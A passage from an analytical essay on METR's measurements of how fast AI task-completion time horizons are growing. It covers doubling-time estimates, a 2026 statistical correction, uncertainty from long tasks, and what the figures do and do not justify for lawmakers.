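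Anyone who put the two figures side by side would conclude that progress had become more than twice as fast in ten months. But they cover different periods. The January release also gives the figures needed for a fair comparison:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
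| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new tasks did not change the result for the full period, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models before 2023. Starting the trend in 2024 accounts for about 87 days of the 107-day difference between 196 and 89, and the new tasks account for only 20. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of those 20 days may reflect the choice of tasks rather than a change in AI.

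METR then found that a penalty in its statistical model had made the curve relating task length to success too shallow, which inflated the results of the strongest models. The correction of March 3, 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less, as METR (2026) explained later that month. The explanation gives no corrected doubling time, but one can be estimated roughly. At one doubling every 89 days, two years contain about 8.2 doublings. Lowering the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so the doubling time becomes about 93 days.

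The mistake was therefore small compared with the existing uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was just under 12 hours, but using only the tasks that METR keeps private lowers it to a little over 7. The METR researcher who wrote the explanation also altered the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Most reasonable changes to the method lowered the horizons of recent models, usually within their wide error margins.

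The long tasks are the weakest part of the evidence for a speed-up. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, the newest models would lose one doubling, and the 89 days would become about 101. A week before the January release, METR (2026) published a note in which one of the original paper's main authors reports a colleague's concern that such errors could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

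People who cited the number seldom included these qualifications. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), technology optimists cite the chart as a sign that AGI is near, people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these things. Marcus, an AI skeptic, complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts about the original paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper itself did not. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph".

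Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher, and blames the research as well as its readers. It argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed them on a small, biased sample of its own peers. It sees the chart's popularity as a sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous and fits a story they already accept. The criticism of the tasks is strong, and METR has made much of the same criticism itself. METR's staff published the list of limitations, the mistake and the alternative results, as a source should if it wants people to believe its next number. A source probably loses less credibility by reporting its own mistake than by having a rival discover it, though that is a guess.

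### Which conclusions survive the revisions

The most robust conclusion is that AI's ability to do software and research tasks has grown several-fold every year. Even at the longest doubling time in METR's error margin for the full series, 223 days, the time horizon triples in a year. A law that defines dangerous models by what they could do when it passed will soon be out of date. A review every two years is too slow, because over that period the horizon grows 13-fold at the slower trend and nearly 300-fold at the faster one.

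The claim that growth has sped up is also fairly strong, since it holds on both sets of tasks and the March correction barely affects it. The new error margin for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. How much growth has sped up is far less certain, because the estimate depends on a few recent models and on long tasks that people mostly haven't been timed on.

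Predictions of dates are too sensitive to their assumptions to meet the standard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in the January release. A month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, is about five doublings away. Reaching it would take 32 months at the long-run rate and less than 15 at the recent one. According to METR's note, in one well-known forecast, changing a single assumption about how growth accelerates moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

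Some decisions don't depend on which date is right. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to write and bring into force a rule on systems that can do month-long projects. At the slower rate, the legislature has over a year to spare, and at the faster rate it is already late. If being late is ten times as bad as starting too soon, the legislature should begin drafting whenever the chance of the faster rate is above about 9%.

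A law should not use a time horizon as an exact trigger. If strict duties began at 10 hours, they would apply to Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's standard method but not if it were measured on the private tasks alone. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were even further apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, warned from May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable. A 10-hour horizon could reasonably trigger a review or an outside audit, because a needless audit costs little, but a ban would need several measurements that agreed.

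METR's time horizons never supported conclusions about jobs, before or after the revisions. The tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and the METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The horizons are also set at a 50% success rate, which is too low for many uses. The *International AI Safety Report* says that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, at a time when METR's figure for the best model was about five hours. Both can be right because METR's figure doesn't require reliable success. A legislator who hears only one figure will get a very different impression from one who hears only the other.

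By the arithmetic for early claims, researchers could tell officials without hedging that the software tasks AI can do have been getting at least three times longer every year. They should hedge the 89-day figure, giving its starting date, the kind of task and the error margin in the same sentence, and expect to revise it. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, and that measuring stronger models this way would require longer tasks.
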